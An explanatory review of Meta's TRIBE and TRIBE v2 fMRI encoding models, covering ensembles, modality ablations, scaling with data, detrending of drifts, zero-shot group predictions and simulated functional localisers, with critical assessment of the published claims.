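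Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller version on the four films from the training set, holding out one film at a time. Averaged over the four people, one pretrained model scored 0.179. A plain average of predictions from four families of models scored 0.196, and choosing the weights separately for each network raised this to 0.204. They had already used these films while developing the system, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

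The gain of 0.017 from plain averaging is larger than any in the table of contest ensembles. That makes sense because models built on different features make more varied errors than models that share features. All of TRIBE's 1,000 models used the same three extractors, so an ensemble that also varied the extractors might have scored higher. Using separate weights for each network helped too, which gives some support to Scotti and Tripathy's view that weighting matters, at least when the averaged models are very different.

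But the score of 0.2551 is not directly comparable with TRIBE's, because Zhang and colleagues built their entry in stages and used the returned scores for each person and film to help set the final mixture. The mixture has 24 coefficients, one for each combination of person and film. MedARC similarly selected its best submission for each film, but the coefficients allow much finer adjustment. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their result as adaptive, not as an untouched test of generalization. The system might lose part of its lead over TRIBE on six new films if there were no scores to help set the mixture.

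## What does TRIBE show about where the brain combines sight, sound and language?

TRIBE predicts activity in the associative cortex up to 30 percent better from picture, sound and dialogue together than from any one of them alone. D'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that the model captures interactions between the modalities. The gain shows that activity in these areas is related to more than one modality, but a brain area can produce such a gain without combining them.

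### Retraining with fewer modalities

D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE again with only one or two of its inputs, under the same conditions as the full model, and scored each version on their validation sessions:

| Inputs | Average encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.22 |
| Audio | 0.24 |
| Video | 0.25 |
| Text and video (the best pair) | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.31 |

Adding text to video raises the score by 0.05, but adding audio to both raises it by only 0.01. The likely reason is that the modalities overlap. When several predictions are unrelated to one another, the squares of their correlations with the recording add up, so the three together would have scored at least

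√(0.22² + 0.24² + 0.25²) = 0.41

The soundtrack adds little beyond music, noises, laughter and tone of voice to a model that already has the transcript and the picture. Still, an average gain of 0.01 could come from a gain of 0.10 in a tenth of the parcels and none elsewhere.

The average can also rise without any parcel benefiting from two modalities. If video predicted only visual areas and text only language areas, a model with both would do better overall because it had the right input for each area. D'Ascoli and colleagues therefore compared the full model with the best single-modality model in each parcel. The full model usually predicted better, with the largest gains, of up to 30 percent, in associative areas such as the prefrontal cortex and the region where the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes meet. In the primary visual cortex, it did worse than video alone.

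The 30 percent gain applies only to the parcels that improved most, and the preprint doesn't give the scores behind it. It could be a rise from 0.10 to 0.13 or from 0.30 to 0.39. The map of these gains shows only subject 1, but when d'Ascoli and colleagues repeated the comparison with TRIBE v2, they again found the largest gains where the three lobes meet.

The loss in the primary visual cortex is probably due more to how the model was trained than to how the brain works. An ideal model would learn to ignore sound and text where they don't help, but a real one can fit noise in the extra inputs. The loss therefore isn't evidence that sound has no effect on this area.

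### Why a gain doesn't prove integration

Scotti and Tripathy count this analysis among TRIBE's key contributions and think it reinforces the idea that complex brain regions integrate several sensory streams. But combining video and audio can improve predictions for a parcel even if none of its neurons responds to both. Suppose half the neurons respond to the faces on screen, the other half respond to the voices, and faces and voices vary independently. If a video model and an audio model each have a correlation of 0.25 with the parcel's signal, a model with both inputs reaches √(0.25² + 0.25²), or 0.35. That is a gain of 41 percent, compared with at most 30 percent for TRIBE.

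Combining two imperfect descriptions of the same thing can also improve predictions. The dialogue and the picture may both indicate that two characters are arguing, and a model that has both can identify the argument more reliably. Extra features help in this way even within one modality. In *MultiFlow*, which used the same recordings, the best single source of visual features scored 0.193, and several visual sources together scored 0.204.

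A stricter test would look for responses to combinations, such as a smile that accompanies a hostile line. For each parcel, researchers could fit the best weighted sum of the three single-modality predictions and check whether the full model predicts the response better. The preprint doesn't include this comparison.

The native-fusion experiments by Gokce and colleagues come closer. Processing picture, sound and text together may have an advantage because the brain responds to combinations of them. The picture could also help the AI model identify sounds, which would improve its features for brain areas that respond to sound alone.

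### Running the trained model on one modality

In a second experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues blanked the trained three-modality model's inputs two at a time, as modality dropout does during training, without retraining the model. They then coloured each parcel of subject 1's cortex according to the single input that predicted it best. Audio was the best predictor around the temporal gyrus, and video was best in the occipital cortex and parts of the parietal cortex. Text was best in large parts of the parietal and prefrontal lobes, which they link to its richer semantic content.

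The map shows only which modality came first in each parcel, not by how much, so text can come first across much of the cortex and still have the lowest average in the retraining experiment.

The two experiments also measure different things. A retrained text model learns to predict brain activity as well as it can from text. The masked model trained mostly with several inputs present, and at the standard dropout rate it received text alone in only about 3 percent of training draws. Its score with text alone therefore depends on how much it learned to rely on each input.

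Gokce and colleagues use yet another method for MIRAGE. They call a modality dominant in a parcel if removing it from the full set lowers the score most. The three methods can disagree about a parcel as simple as one that becomes active whenever somebody speaks, which both the transcript and the soundtrack reveal:

| Method | What it measures | Likely result for the speech parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with one modality | What the modality can predict by itself | Text and audio both score well |
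| Mask the other two in a trained model | What the trained network gets from the modality | Depends on which input the network came to rely on |
| Remove one modality from the full set | What the other two cannot replace | Removing either text or audio costs little |

D'Ascoli and colleagues also made a map that colours each parcel by how well each input predicts it when the other two are masked. Text and audio overlap in the superior temporal lobe, and video and audio overlap in the ventral and dorsal visual cortices. They present these overlaps as new insights into how the brain may integrate the senses, but an overlap means only that either input predicts the parcel. Since the transcript and the soundtrack contain the same words, text and audio would probably overlap even in an area that only processes speech.

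To make the colours easier to read, the researchers subtracted the smallest of the three scores from all of them. A parcel that scored 0.20 for each of text, audio and video would therefore have three zeros and no colour. This hides the parcels to which all three modalities contribute equally, even though those parcels are natural candidates for areas that combine the modalities.

### How much earlier dialogue matters

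D'Ascoli and colleagues also tested a text-only version of TRIBE, varying how many preceding words Llama received with each word. The scores kept rising up to 1,024 words, or several minutes of conversation, without levelling off. The researchers take this as confirmation that TRIBE captures meaning over spans far longer than a word or sentence. That is plausible, since getting a joke late in an episode of *Friends* may depend on remembering something a character said five minutes earlier.

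The gain may have other explanations. The text-only model had no access to the picture, and a long stretch of dialogue can reveal who is in the scene and where it takes place. Some of the gain may therefore come from text supplying missing visual information. If so, the gain would be smaller in the full model. Long contexts may also make the embeddings change more slowly from one word to the next, which could help the model predict the slow BOLD signal. Early in a transcript, the amount of preceding text also indicates how much time has passed, which could help the model predict slow drifts in the recording.

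One way to separate these explanations would be to keep the most recent 100 words and replace the earlier ones with dialogue from another episode. If the story matters, the gain from the longer context should disappear. The preprint doesn't report such a control.

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, who placed fourth, found that the effect of context can depend strongly on the AI model. They gave multimodal models between 10 and 40 seconds of film and tested the resulting features on *Friends*. The smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni improved slightly, from 0.243 with 10 seconds to 0.247 with 40. The smaller version of InternVL3 peaked at 0.233 with 20 seconds and fell to 0.205 with 40. Both models were tested on the same brain recordings, so the fall must come from how InternVL3 handles long inputs. The team also widened the convolution in its encoder from 67 to 97 seconds, but this did not improve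 the results.

### Films and features can distort the ranking

Pictures, sounds and words are closely correlated in films. When a character speaks, the shot often shows moving lips, the soundtrack contains a voice and the transcript contains words. A model given only the pictures can therefore predict some activity in the auditory cortex, but this doesn't show that the auditory cortex responds to pictures.

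The ranking of the modalities also depends on which AI models supply the features. Four teams tested each modality separately on recordings of the same people watching mostly or only *Friends*, and obtained three different orders:

| Study | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Torrico Villanueva and colleagues | 0.230 | 0.173 | 0.229 |
| *MultiFlow* | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.204 |
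| Scholz and colleagues (subject 1 only) | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.156 |

Torrico Villanueva and colleagues used the same language model as TRIBE and also took their video features from V-JEPA 2, so it makes sense that the two studies differ most in audio. They gave Whisper 1.49 seconds of sound at a time, while TRIBE's audio model processes 60 seconds at once, including sound the viewer has not yet heard. Audio may look more important in TRIBE simply because its audio features contain more context.

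A model's features can also lack the information that a brain area responds to. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested this on TRIBE v2, which averages its video features over the whole frame, as TRIBE does. In a real brain, a flickering checkerboard on the left of the visual field activates the right visual cortex, but TRIBE v2 predicted no significant difference between the two sides. When Strawa compared the model's predictions for moving and still dots, 22 percent of the most motion-selective 1 percent of cortical points fell within MT+, a motion area that covers 0.42 percent of the cortex. The features evidently retain information about motion but not about position.

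Some parietal areas help direct gaze and attention, for which position is important, but TRIBE's video features don't preserve positions. This may be part of why text predicts parts of the parietal cortex best in the masking experiment. A video model that kept positions might predict some of those parts better than text does.

### The claim that sight and sound dominate

Abdollahi, Mansouri Majoumerd and colleagues (2025), who also entered the challenge, reached a different conclusion about language in *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain*. They used visual features from X-CLIP, a video model, and audio features from a small version of Whisper. Adding text features from BERT brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests, so the team dropped them. They suggest that when people follow a film in a familiar language, continuous sights and sounds may drive most brain activity and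 make the text largely redundant.

Abdollahi and colleagues concede that the result could reflect limitations of their models, and evidence from stronger models suggests that it does. *MultiFlow* includes the same comparison with newer extractors. Adding text to video and audio raised the score from 0.282 to 0.302, while adding audio to video and text raised it by less than 0.003. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found that removing Llama from their five sources lowered the score by 0.014, more than removing any other source, while removing Whisper lowered it by only 0.001. In TRIBE, text must add about 0.01 or more to audio and video, because no pair scored above 0.30.

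The entry by Abdollahi and colleagues was also much less accurate. Their best models scored 0.218 on season 7 of *Friends* and 0.105 on the unfamiliar films, where TRIBE scored about twice as high. They fitted their linear model without a penalty on large weights, and they mention that the many text features risked overfitting. They could easily have missed a useful signal in the text.

Without the transcript, the model still receives information about language, because Whisper learned to transcribe speech and its features carry information about the words. At most, the result shows that a transcript added little to a speech model's features in this encoder. It doesn't show that sights and sounds dominate the brain's response.

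### Does the best predictor give the best explanation?

D'Ascoli and colleagues defend drawing conclusions from TRIBE with the principle that "epistemology is ordered", meaning that scientific insights are most legitimate when they come from the model that predicts best. They argue that winning the contest therefore gives their approach scientific credit. Gifford and colleagues, who organised the contest, don't think better prediction explains anything by itself, and they expect researchers to confirm in real brains any finding made on simulated responses.

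The dispute over language gives the principle some support. Text did not improve a weak model's predictions but did improve those of several stronger models, and it is reasonable to believe the stronger ones. But the principle doesn't help much when models predict almost equally well. TRIBE beat the fourth-placed entry by only 0.006, yet audio is nearly as useful as video in one model and much less useful in the other. If only the best predictor counted, TRIBE's maps would also have been superseded in May 2026, when MIRAGE outscored it on the contest films. And the ablations apparently used single models, tested on sessions that were probably mostly *Friends*, whereas TRIBE won the contest with an ensemble of 1,000 models, tested on six unfamiliar films.

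In the later TRIBE v2 paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the "black box" nature of deep networks can obscure the basis of their predictions. Better prediction alone won't solve this as long as sight, sound and language occur together in the training films. Researchers could separate sight from sound by scanning people while they watch a scene without sound, hear it without the picture, and watch it once with the right soundtrack and once with a wrong one. If a brain area combines sight and sound, its response to the matching pair should differ from the sum of its responses to picture and sound alone, and it should change when the soundtrack no longer fits.

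## What did TRIBE v2 keep from the winning design, and what did it change?

TRIBE v2 keeps the contest model's basic pipeline, but it predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortex instead of in 1,000 parcels. Unlike the contest model, it can also make predictions for people who were not in its training data.

Meta released TRIBE v2 on 26 March 2026 with a paper, code, trained weights and a demonstration website, according to its announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026). A version of the paper dated 7 May followed on the preprint server arXiv. The trained weights make v2 much easier to use than the contest model, which outsiders have to train themselves. According to Brain Encoding Response Generator's guide to running the model, *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, users only need to supply one video, audio or text file. The software extracts the soundtrack from a video and transcribes the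 speech. If given a text file, it first converts the text to synthetic speech.

The CC BY-NC licence lets people use and adapt the model non-commercially if they give credit. The model's Hugging Face page at first listed CC BY, which allows commercial use, but Meta corrected the label on 27 March.

### What stayed the same

TRIBE v2 takes its features from the same three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 and V-JEPA 2, and puts them on the same grid of two time steps per second. A transformer with eight layers and eight heads combines them. Training still blanks modalities at random, and a subject layer still maps the transformer's output to predictions for each person.

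V2 therefore inherits the limits of those features, such as the loss of most information about position in the picture.

These are the main differences:

| | TRIBE (2025) | TRIBE v2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 4 | 25 |
| Predicted locations | 1,000 cortical parcels | 20,484 cortical points, or 8,802 voxels below the cortex |
| Numbers per modality | 1,024 | 384 |
| Weights in the transformer | 906 million | 127 million |
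| Interval between predictions | 1.49 seconds | 1 second |
| Length of a window | 149 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Probability of blanking a modality | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Output layer for unknown people | No | Yes |
| Removal of slow drifts | No | Yes |
| Networks | 1,000 in the contest entry | 1 in the release |

### Finer targets and a smaller transformer

D'Ascoli and colleagues listed the contest's coarse parcels as one of the first model's limitations. For v2, they used fsaverage5, a standard mesh of the cortical surface with 10,242 points in each hemisphere. The signal at each point comes from a ball with a radius of 3 millimetres, centred halfway through the thickness of the cortex. A few of the points lie on the medial wall, where the hemispheres join and there is no cortex.

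The 8,802 voxels come from eight structures below the cortex, including the hippocampus, the amygdala and the thalamus. One of the eight, the lateral ventricles, consists of fluid-filled cavities that contain no neurons. Each v2 network predicts either the cortical points or the deeper voxels, and the released network predicts only the cortical points.

Having more outputs makes the subject layer far larger. Each of the 25 people has a separate weight for every combination of transformer output and cortical point. The transformer now has 3 × 384 = 1,152 outputs, so the layer contains

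25 × 1,152 × 20,484 = 589,939,200

weights, compared with about 12 million in the contest model. The transformer has only about 127 million, so most of the weights in v2 are now in its last layer.

Memory limits probably explain why each modality shrank from 1,024 numbers to 384, although d'Ascoli and colleagues don't give a reason. At the old width of 3,072, the subject layer and transformer would have had about 2.5 billion weights. Training with the AdamW optimiser stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages, which together take up 16 bytes at standard precision. The total would have been about 40 gigabytes, and the team trained v2 on a single processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. At the new width, the same calculation gives about 11 gigabytes.

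The released network differs slightly from the one in the paper. According to Docs.rs, it has an extra linear layer that expands the 1,152 outputs to 2,048 before the final layer. The setting is called a "low-rank head", although that name normally refers to a layer that narrows the data to reduce the number of weights. If the team trained the model for all 25 people this way, the subject layer had about 1.05 billion weights.

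None of those personal layers appears to be in the release. Even the 590 million weights in the paper's version would take up more than three times the space of the whole released file. Users therefore can't use the released model to predict the response of a particular contest subject, such as subject 1.

### Where "70x" comes from

Meta claims "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models" in its announcement but doesn't show the calculation. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* puts v2's output at 70,000 voxels, and Meta likely divided that by the contest model's 1,000 parcels.

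The paper doesn't support the figure of 70,000. Its cortical and subcortical targets add up to 29,286, about 29 times as many as the contest model had. The released network has 20,484, about 20.5 times as many. Because those points are spread over a surface, they are only about 4.5 times (the square root of 20.5) as close together as the contest model's.

The comparison with "similar models" is also generous to v2. Many encoding models, including those in the Gallant Lab's tutorials, already make a separate prediction for each voxel, so v2 has no such advantage over them. The number of outputs also doesn't show whether the model can predict differences between neighbouring points.

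### One prediction per second

The recordings used for v2 come from several laboratories whose scanners took images at different intervals. D'Ascoli and colleagues converted them all to one value per second by linear interpolation, which estimates the values between neighbouring images by drawing a straight line from one to the next. For the contest recordings, this turns the about 67 images in every 100 seconds into 100 values.

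This adds no information about the brain. It may make the signal slightly easier to predict, because a value halfway between two images is their average and contains less random noise than either. The window still has 100 outputs, but it now covers 100 seconds instead of 149, so the transformer has less of the film to use.

The laboratories had also aligned their recordings to different brain templates. The team would have preferred to process all the raw data the same way, but missing information and inconsistent file formats made this impractical, so they projected each dataset from its own template onto the common surface.

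### An output layer for unknown people

TRIBE v2 adds an output layer for an "unseen subject". During training, each prediction has a 10 percent chance of using this shared layer instead of the person's own weights. The loss function still compares the prediction with that person's recording.

Because the common layer makes the same prediction for everybody, it learns to predict something close to the average response. Suppose that at one moment, activity at some point on the cortex is 0.8 in Anna and 0.2 in Ben. The single prediction that minimises the squared error for both is 0.5. The layer therefore allows zero-shot prediction, which means prediction for people or tasks the model wasn't trained on. It is best suited to predicting the group response, the average response of many people to the same stimulus, rather than the response of a particular new person.

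The paper also describes a subject embedding like the contest model's, but the released network has none. That makes sense, because an unknown person would not have an embedding.

To match individuals more closely, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned v2, continuing its training on recordings from new people. Size was again a problem, because a full output layer has 23.6 million weights per person, or 7.6 billion for the 321 people in one test dataset. By the same estimate of 16 bytes per weight, training them would take about 120 gigabytes of memory.

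The team reduced this with a low-rank factorisation. They replaced the common output layer, a grid of 1,152 by 20,484 weights, with the product of two thinner grids that approximates it:

W (1,152 × 20,484) ≈ A (1,152 × 128) · B (128 × 20,484)

Everybody shares A, and each new person gets a copy of B, which fine-tuning then adjusts. That leaves 2.6 million weights per person, or about 840 million for all 321 people. This design limits each person's predicted brain images to weighted sums of 128 fixed patterns, even though each image has 20,484 points.

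### Who was in the training data

Meta trained v2 on 451.6 hours of recordings from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. The paper gives the following breakdown:

| Dataset | Material | People | Hours of fMRI | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNeuroMod | *Friends* and four films | 4 | 268.7 | Training |
| Lebel2023 | Spoken stories | 8 | 85.8 | Training |
| BoldMoments | Three-second clips with sound but no speech | 10 | 61.9 | Training |
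| Wen2017 | Silent video clips | 3 | 35.2 | Training |
| Little Prince | Audiobook | 112 | 180.2 | Test |
| Human Connectome Project | Films | 176 | 178.7 | Test |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Full-length films | 86 | 160.6 | Test |
| Narratives | Spoken stories | 321 | 146.6 | Test |

Many descriptions of v2 overstate the number of people it was trained on, which was 25. The abstract by d'Ascoli and colleagues refers to "over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects", which is the total for training and testing. Meta's announcement contrasts the contest model's four participants with "more than 700 healthy volunteers". The Decoder accordingly reports that Meta trained v2 on all 720 people. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), a study that uses the model, says v2 was trained on more than 500 hours of data from more than 700 people.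 The Brain Encoding Response Generator's guide gives the figure as 25 in one paragraph and 720 in another.

The team trained on test participants' recordings only in the fine-tuning experiments, and the released weights don't include that training.

D'Ascoli and colleagues deliberately trained the model on data from participants who spent an average of 18 hours each in the scanner, and tested it on data from participants who averaged just under one. They cite earlier evidence that encoding models do better when they learn from many hours per person. For testing, a reliable group average requires many people who all saw or heard the same thing.

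The four contest participants supply about 60 percent of the training hours, so the data differ less from the contest's than you might expect from the headline numbers. The other three datasets add speech without pictures, pictures without sound, and sound without speech, so v2 learns from real recordings with missing modalities as well as from artificial blanking. The higher blanking rate also helps prepare it for such recordings. At a rate of 0.3, the network receives only one modality in about 19 percent of draws, up from about 10 percent at 0.2.

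But only the CNeuroMod recordings combine picture, sound and dialogue, and they come from the same four people as in the contest. When v2 predicts an average person's response to an ordinary film, it uses what it learned about that combination from those four people.

### The contest score belongs to the 2025 entry

The v2 paper reproduces the contest ranking under a caption that mistakenly reads "TRIBE v2 achieves the first place in the Algonauts 2025 brain prediction competition". The average of 0.2146 and the four individual scores are identical to those in the 2025 preprint on the original TRIBE, and the v2 paper's main text correctly credits an "earlier iteration" of the architecture.

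The released v2 could not have produced the winning 2025 entry, because it predicts activity at different brain locations and time intervals. It was also trained on brain signals that the team had processed differently. The 2025 entry averaged the predictions of 1,000 networks, while the v2 paper mentions no ensemble. D'Ascoli and colleagues report no v2 score for the six contest films, so the paper doesn't show whether v2 would have won.

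### Removing slow drifts

An fMRI signal can drift up or down over a session for reasons unrelated to the film, such as changes in the scanner's temperature or a head slowly settling into its support. The contest data still contained these drifts, but d'Ascoli and colleagues removed them for v2. This step, called detrending, is usually done by fitting a straight line to each location's signal over the recording and subtracting it.

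A drift can raise a model's score considerably. If a steady rise accounts for 4 percent of the variance in a signal, a prediction of only a rising line has a correlation of 0.20 with that signal (the square root of 0.04), about the same as TRIBE's winning average. A model could score that well without predicting any response to the film.

To exploit a drift, a model needs some indication of how much of the recording has passed, and the drift has to run in the same direction often enough for the model to learn it. A long context can indicate how much has passed, for example through the opening credits or the amount of earlier dialogue. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that without detrending, their model could use drifts to spuriously raise its scores in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict.

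They say drifts were especially prominent in two datasets, the silent clips of Wen2017 and the spoken stories of Lebel2023. Detrending lowered the scores significantly, though they don't say by how much. They accepted the loss because the lower scores better reflect how useful the model is for later research.

They report no such test on the contest recordings, so it is unclear whether drifts contributed to TRIBE's score of 0.2146. Every team had the same data, and other entries also used long stretches of film, so drifts would not necessarily have favoured TRIBE. Researchers could check by detrending recordings that a contest model did not train on and rescoring its predictions. Until then, scores from before and after detrending should not be compared directly, even for the same four people.

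### Does more data keep helping?

D'Ascoli and colleagues argue that models like TRIBE will improve as recordings accumulate. In 2025, they trained the contest model on increasing numbers of sessions and reported that performance rose strongly and had "not reached a plateau". They repeated the experiment with v2, varying the hours of CNeuroMod recordings per person, and found that performance rose log-linearly, again without a plateau.

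Scotti and Tripathy described the 2025 curve as "sub-linear and plateauing". They also pointed out that it lacks the clean power law found in large language models, where the error falls by a constant proportion each time the amount of data doubles.

The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. In a log-linear relationship, the score after *h* hours of training data is

score = *a* + *b* log₂(*h*)

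so each doubling of the data adds the same amount, *b*. Suppose that *b* is 0.02. Going from 16 to 32 hours adds 0.02, but the next 0.02 takes another 32 hours, and the one after that takes 64. Plotted against hours, such a curve becomes steadily flatter, although it never reaches a limit. It is sub-linear, as Scotti and Tripathy observed, and it has no plateau, as d'Ascoli and colleagues maintain.

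They do disagree about what happens next. Noise in the recordings limits the score, so each doubling must eventually add less. That slowdown could be hard to detect in the contest data. If the score approached its limit as a power law with an exponent of 0.1, each doubling would add 7 percent less than the one before. The last of the six doublings between 1 and 64 hours would still add about 70 percent as much as the first. With only four people, that could easily look like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

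Other research supports the logarithmic pattern for this kind of model. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Antonello and colleagues, which found that language encoding models improve with the logarithm of the amount of fMRI data. The 2026 study trained models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories and tested them on signals from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Training on more stories also improved these predictions, mainly at electrodes where the predictions were already good.

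*Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) trained networks to fill in hidden parts of fMRI recordings, using between 110 and 1,800 hours of data. The error on new recordings from the same project followed a strict power law as the amount of training data grew. Predicting a recording from a film is a quite different task, so this doesn't show that TRIBE's curve will behave the same way.

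The scaling curve for v2 shows the effect of adding more hours of recordings from the same four people, made while they watched *Friends* and four films. It doesn't show whether a thousand hours from a thousand people would improve predictions as much as a thousand hours from a few. This matters because D'Ascoli and colleagues write that v2 is "uniquely positioned" to benefit as public collections of brain recordings expand, and those collections often grow by adding many people for about an hour each, like the four test datasets.

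Model size may matter as well. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) trained networks on brain recordings from more than 200 datasets and found that extra data helped larger networks more, which suggests that model size should increase with the amount of data. Its networks learn from brain recordings, not from films, so the result may not apply to TRIBE. V2 used more data than the original TRIBE but a transformer one seventh the size, and d'Ascoli and colleagues don't report how a larger one would change its scores.

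## How well does TRIBE v2 predict new people, new experiments and new uses?

Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicts the average brain response of a new group of people better than a scan of a typical member of that group does. It also reproduces the broad results of several classic experiments on vision and language, but not results that depend on an object's position in view or the pitch of a sound. Its synthetic brain recordings have helped other AI models decode images, but its predicted brain activity did not reveal which moments of YouTube videos people replay.

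### Predicting the average of a new group

D'Ascoli and colleagues tested v2 on the four datasets they had kept out of training, using its output layer for unknown people. They averaged the recordings of everyone who had seen or heard the same material and correlated this average with v2's prediction. For comparison, they correlated each person's recording with the average of the other people's.

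In all four datasets, v2's prediction matched the group response better than most individual recordings did. The gap was widest for the Human Connectome Project, where v2 reached a correlation of nearly 0.4, about twice that of the median participant. Participants in that project watched films in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a less noisy signal than the 3-tesla scanners used for the other datasets.

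This doesn't make v2 better than a brain scan. A single recording contains the response everybody shares, the person's own way of responding, and noise. Both the person's own way of responding and the noise lower the recording's score in the test, although only the noise isn't real brain activity. V2's prediction contains no scanner noise, and its training pushed the common output layer towards the average.

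A rough calculation puts the 0.4 in perspective. Suppose one person's recording has a correlation of r with the shared response, and that the rest of the signal is unrelated from person to person. The average of k people's recordings then has a correlation with the shared response of

√(k r² / (1 + (k − 1) r²))

If r is 0.2, averaging five people gives a correlation of 0.42 and averaging twenty gives 0.67. V2 therefore estimates the group response to a new film about as well as scanning five people would. Its predictions could help researchers plan a study, but they can't replace it.

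V2's prediction is much less informative about any one person. Under the same assumptions, its correlation with a single recording would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, at a typical point on the cortex.

Meta also announced zero-shot prediction for new languages, but there is less evidence for this. One test dataset comes from a multilingual collection of recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*, but d'Ascoli and colleagues don't discuss results for each language separately. When they later simulated experiments that used French sentences, they translated the sentences into English first.

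A smaller model has since beaten v2 at predicting brain responses to speech. *RABBiT* (Moussa and Toneva, 2026) describes a network that takes only sound as input and is about 80 times smaller than v2. In tests on 324 people from two of v2's own test datasets, *Narratives* and *The Little Prince*, the network predicted the group response more accurately than v2 in auditory and language areas.

RABBiT is a specialist, so this doesn't make it a better model of the whole cortex. But it learned only from recordings of the six CNeuroMod participants watching *Friends*, and adding recordings of people listening to stories didn't consistently improve it. Unlike v2, it also adjusts its speech model while training on brain recordings. Good predictions for new listeners evidently don't require a training set as large and varied as v2's.

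### Adapting the model to one person

To predict individuals, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned v2 on up to an hour of each new person's recordings and tested it on the rest. They adjusted all the model's weights in a single pass through the data. Fine-tuning raised the scores in all four datasets, to between two and four times those of a linear model trained from scratch on the same person.

The linear model uses the same features as v2 but replaces the transformer with a nine-second convolution. It uses only linear operations to compress the features, combine them over time and map the result to the cortex. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained it for up to 30 passes through the data instead of 15 because it learned more slowly.

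The comparison favours v2 for reasons that have little to do with its architecture. V2 had already been trained on data from 25 people, while the linear model started from random weights. V2 can also use 100 seconds of film, and tests by Torrico Villanueva and colleagues showed that a longer window helps even a linear model.

The linear model also had far too many weights for the data. Its output layer alone had 23.6 million, while an hour of recordings at one image per second provides 3,600 images. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained it without a ridge penalty.

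A fairer test, which D'Ascoli and colleagues don't report, would train the linear model on the 25 people first and then fine-tune it on each new person. They found that even the linear model benefits from training on several people, so part of the two- to four-fold gain must come from this earlier training.

Less than an hour of scanning may also be enough to adapt a good model to a new person. Moussa and Toneva adapted RABBiT to new listeners with as little as ten minutes of recordings. They adjusted only a small set of weights that describe how a person differs from the average. The adapted model outperformed ridge regression trained on the same ten minutes, with the largest gains in the higher language areas, where people differ most.

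### Simulating classic experiments

Neuroscientists often use functional localisers, short experiments that compare responses to different kinds of stimuli, to find specialised brain areas. For example, the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other pictures. D'Ascoli and colleagues simulated several localisers from Individual Brain Charting, a collection of fMRI recordings from a large battery of such experiments.

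For the vision tests, the researchers turned each picture into a one-second still video and gave v2 one every eight seconds. They took the predicted response five seconds after each picture appeared, averaged it for each category and subtracted the average for the other categories. One of the paper's captions instead describes a regression on the whole predicted signal. The resulting contrast map shows where the model predicts more activity for, say, faces than for the other categories.

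The predicted maps picked out the expected areas for faces, places, bodies and written characters. The language tests also gave the expected broad pattern, although several differed considerably from the original experiments:

| Comparison | Areas that v2 recovered | How the simulation differed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, places, bodies or written characters against other pictures | The fusiform face area, parahippocampal place area, extrastriate body area and visual word-form area | Still videos replaced the pictures |
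| Film segments with and without speech | Auditory association cortex and, less strongly, the superior temporal sulcus and Broca's area | The segments came from different films |
| Speech against natural sounds | The same areas | Few differences |
| Sentences about emotional and physical pain | The temporo-parietal junction and middle temporal gyrus | English speech replaced French text |
| Sentences against word lists | More activity on the left, including areas linked to meaning | English speech replaced French text |
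| Complex against simple sentences | More activity on the left, including Broca's area | English speech replaced French text |

The film test is the weakest of these as evidence about new experiments. D'Ascoli and colleagues couldn't download the original film, so they compared the map measured for it with one v2 predicted for segments from the Algonauts dataset, which supplied about 60 percent of v2's training hours. The paper doesn't specify whether v2 had trained on those segments.

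In the sentence tests, participants read French text, but v2 has no pathway for reading. The researchers translated the text, converted it to synthetic speech and gave v2 both the sound and the words. Subtracting the predicted response to one kind of sentence from the response to another should remove most of the effect of hearing a voice. Still, the agreement between v2's predictions and the participants' brain responses reflects what reading and listening have in common.

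To measure agreement, d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the cortex into 360 parcels, averaged the predicted and measured z-scores within each parcel, and correlated the two sets of averages. A z-score here is the difference between conditions relative to its statistical uncertainty. The correlations for the visual maps were significant, but neighbouring parcels tend to respond alike, so the 360 parcels provide far fewer than 360 independent comparisons.

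Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the agreement would be just as high if v2 predicted every difference at a tenth of its real strength. The test therefore supports using v2 to predict where an effect will appear, but not to estimate how many participants a study would need to detect it.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also point out that the predicted response to a picture peaks after five seconds, as a real BOLD response does. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They shifted the recordings by five seconds before training, so a model that responded instantly to each picture would also appear to peak at five seconds.

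### What outside tests found

Classic localisers are a sensible check, but their results were known in advance. Outside researchers have since tried other experiments, with mixed results.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) started with a random picture and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the model's predicted activity in one brain area relative to the rest of the cortex. Pictures optimised for the fusiform face area developed eyes, noses and mouths. Those optimised for the motion area MT developed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, though the pictures were still. Both results appeared in all five attempts.

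For the place area, the method produced only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as scenes. The face pictures were also far from natural. The best one had a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area, compared with 0.080 for the one photograph of a real face they tried. V2 has evidently learned that this area responds to facial features, but a researcher who used it to find the most effective stimulus could end up with a picture whose high predicted response comes from quirks of the AI model.

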